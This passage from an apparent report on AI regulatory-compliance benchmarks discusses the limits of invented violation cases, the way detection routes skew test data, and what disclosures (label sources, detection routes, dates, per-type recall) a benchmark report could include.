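| EU-Agent-Bench | Which actions somebody noticed | Breaches that a switch can express, in completed trials only |
| MAC-Bench | Which actions somebody noticed | Breaches that a log can reveal, under chosen kinds of pressure |

### Whose idea of a violation?

Critics object that invented cases test whether a system shares the case author's idea of a violation. An author who has never worked in a clinic might write a sale of patient lists as an email with the subject "patient data for sale", while a real seller might describe it as a research partnership. AIReg-Bench had this problem when its early, simple prompts produced violations that the paper calls "exceedingly obvious, superficial, and unrealistic", and improving them took several rounds with legal experts.

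The objection is strong when a language model writes the cases and a similar model is tested on them, because a method the first model can't generate won't appear in the test. Expert reviewers can catch implausible cases but can't tell which plausible ones are missing. A real enforcement file may describe a trick that nobody on the benchmark team would have thought of.

Developers can get some of both advantages by altering real cases. An expert could start with the dental clinic that sold its patient list to a marketing firm, keep the documents, and change what led to its detection, so that the firm never contacts the patients and no one complains. If the assessor flags the original but misses the altered version, it was probably relying on the complaint. The expert still has to imagine how a sale that prompted no complaint would look on paper, but a real case is a much better starting point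 than the text of HIPAA. Of these methods, only reviewing random cases could reveal a kind of violation that neither the authorities nor the test's authors had in mind.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

Readers can correct a score themselves if the developer publishes enough about the cases. For the two types of clinic violation, the essentials might look like this:

| Disclosure | Example |
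|---|---|
| Source of each label | Regulator's final decision, settlement, expert panel or language model |
| Detection route | Patient complaint, breach report, insider's tip or random audit |
| Dates | When the conduct happened, when the authority decided, and when someone last checked for appeals |
| Estimated detection range | Advertising 50% to 70%, quiet sales 5% to 20%, with the method used |
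| Results by violation type | Recall of 95% on 300 advertising cases and 40% on 50 quiet sales, with intervals |

The detection route is probably the least familiar item and one of the most useful. If 280 of the 300 advertising cases began with a patient's complaint, a buyer can see that the test provides little evidence about advertising that no patient noticed. Dates matter for invented cases too, because the rules change. AIReg-Bench describes itself as a snapshot of September 2025, and FinGuard's developers expect to refresh their cases as Chinese rules change.

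The report should also define its error rates in words. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose standards for automated inspectors and consider passing a system that breaks the law an especially serious error. They call this a false positive because they use "positive" to mean compliant. Precision is then the share of passed cases that are lawful, so an assessor that passed everything would have 99% precision if 1% of cases were violations.

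As of December 2026, no published compliance benchmark appears to weight its results by the chance of detection or to report a detection range. The October audit by Sadhu and colleagues is typical of current practice. They drew 100 violations and 100 lawful cases from most of the 20 fields they chose in OmniCompliance-100K. This sampling balances the labels but leaves the mix of violations within each field unchanged. They describe the labels as derived from enforcement text, although Grok assigned them.

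Their main result also shows why weighting alone would not be enough. The four general-purpose models were 90% to 92% accurate with the rule in the input, and their accuracy stayed within four points of that when the rule was deleted. Weights could correct the mix of violations behind such a score, but the models would still reach most of the same verdicts without the rule. Calculating weights for OmniCompliance-100K would also require going back to the sources to find out how each case came to light.
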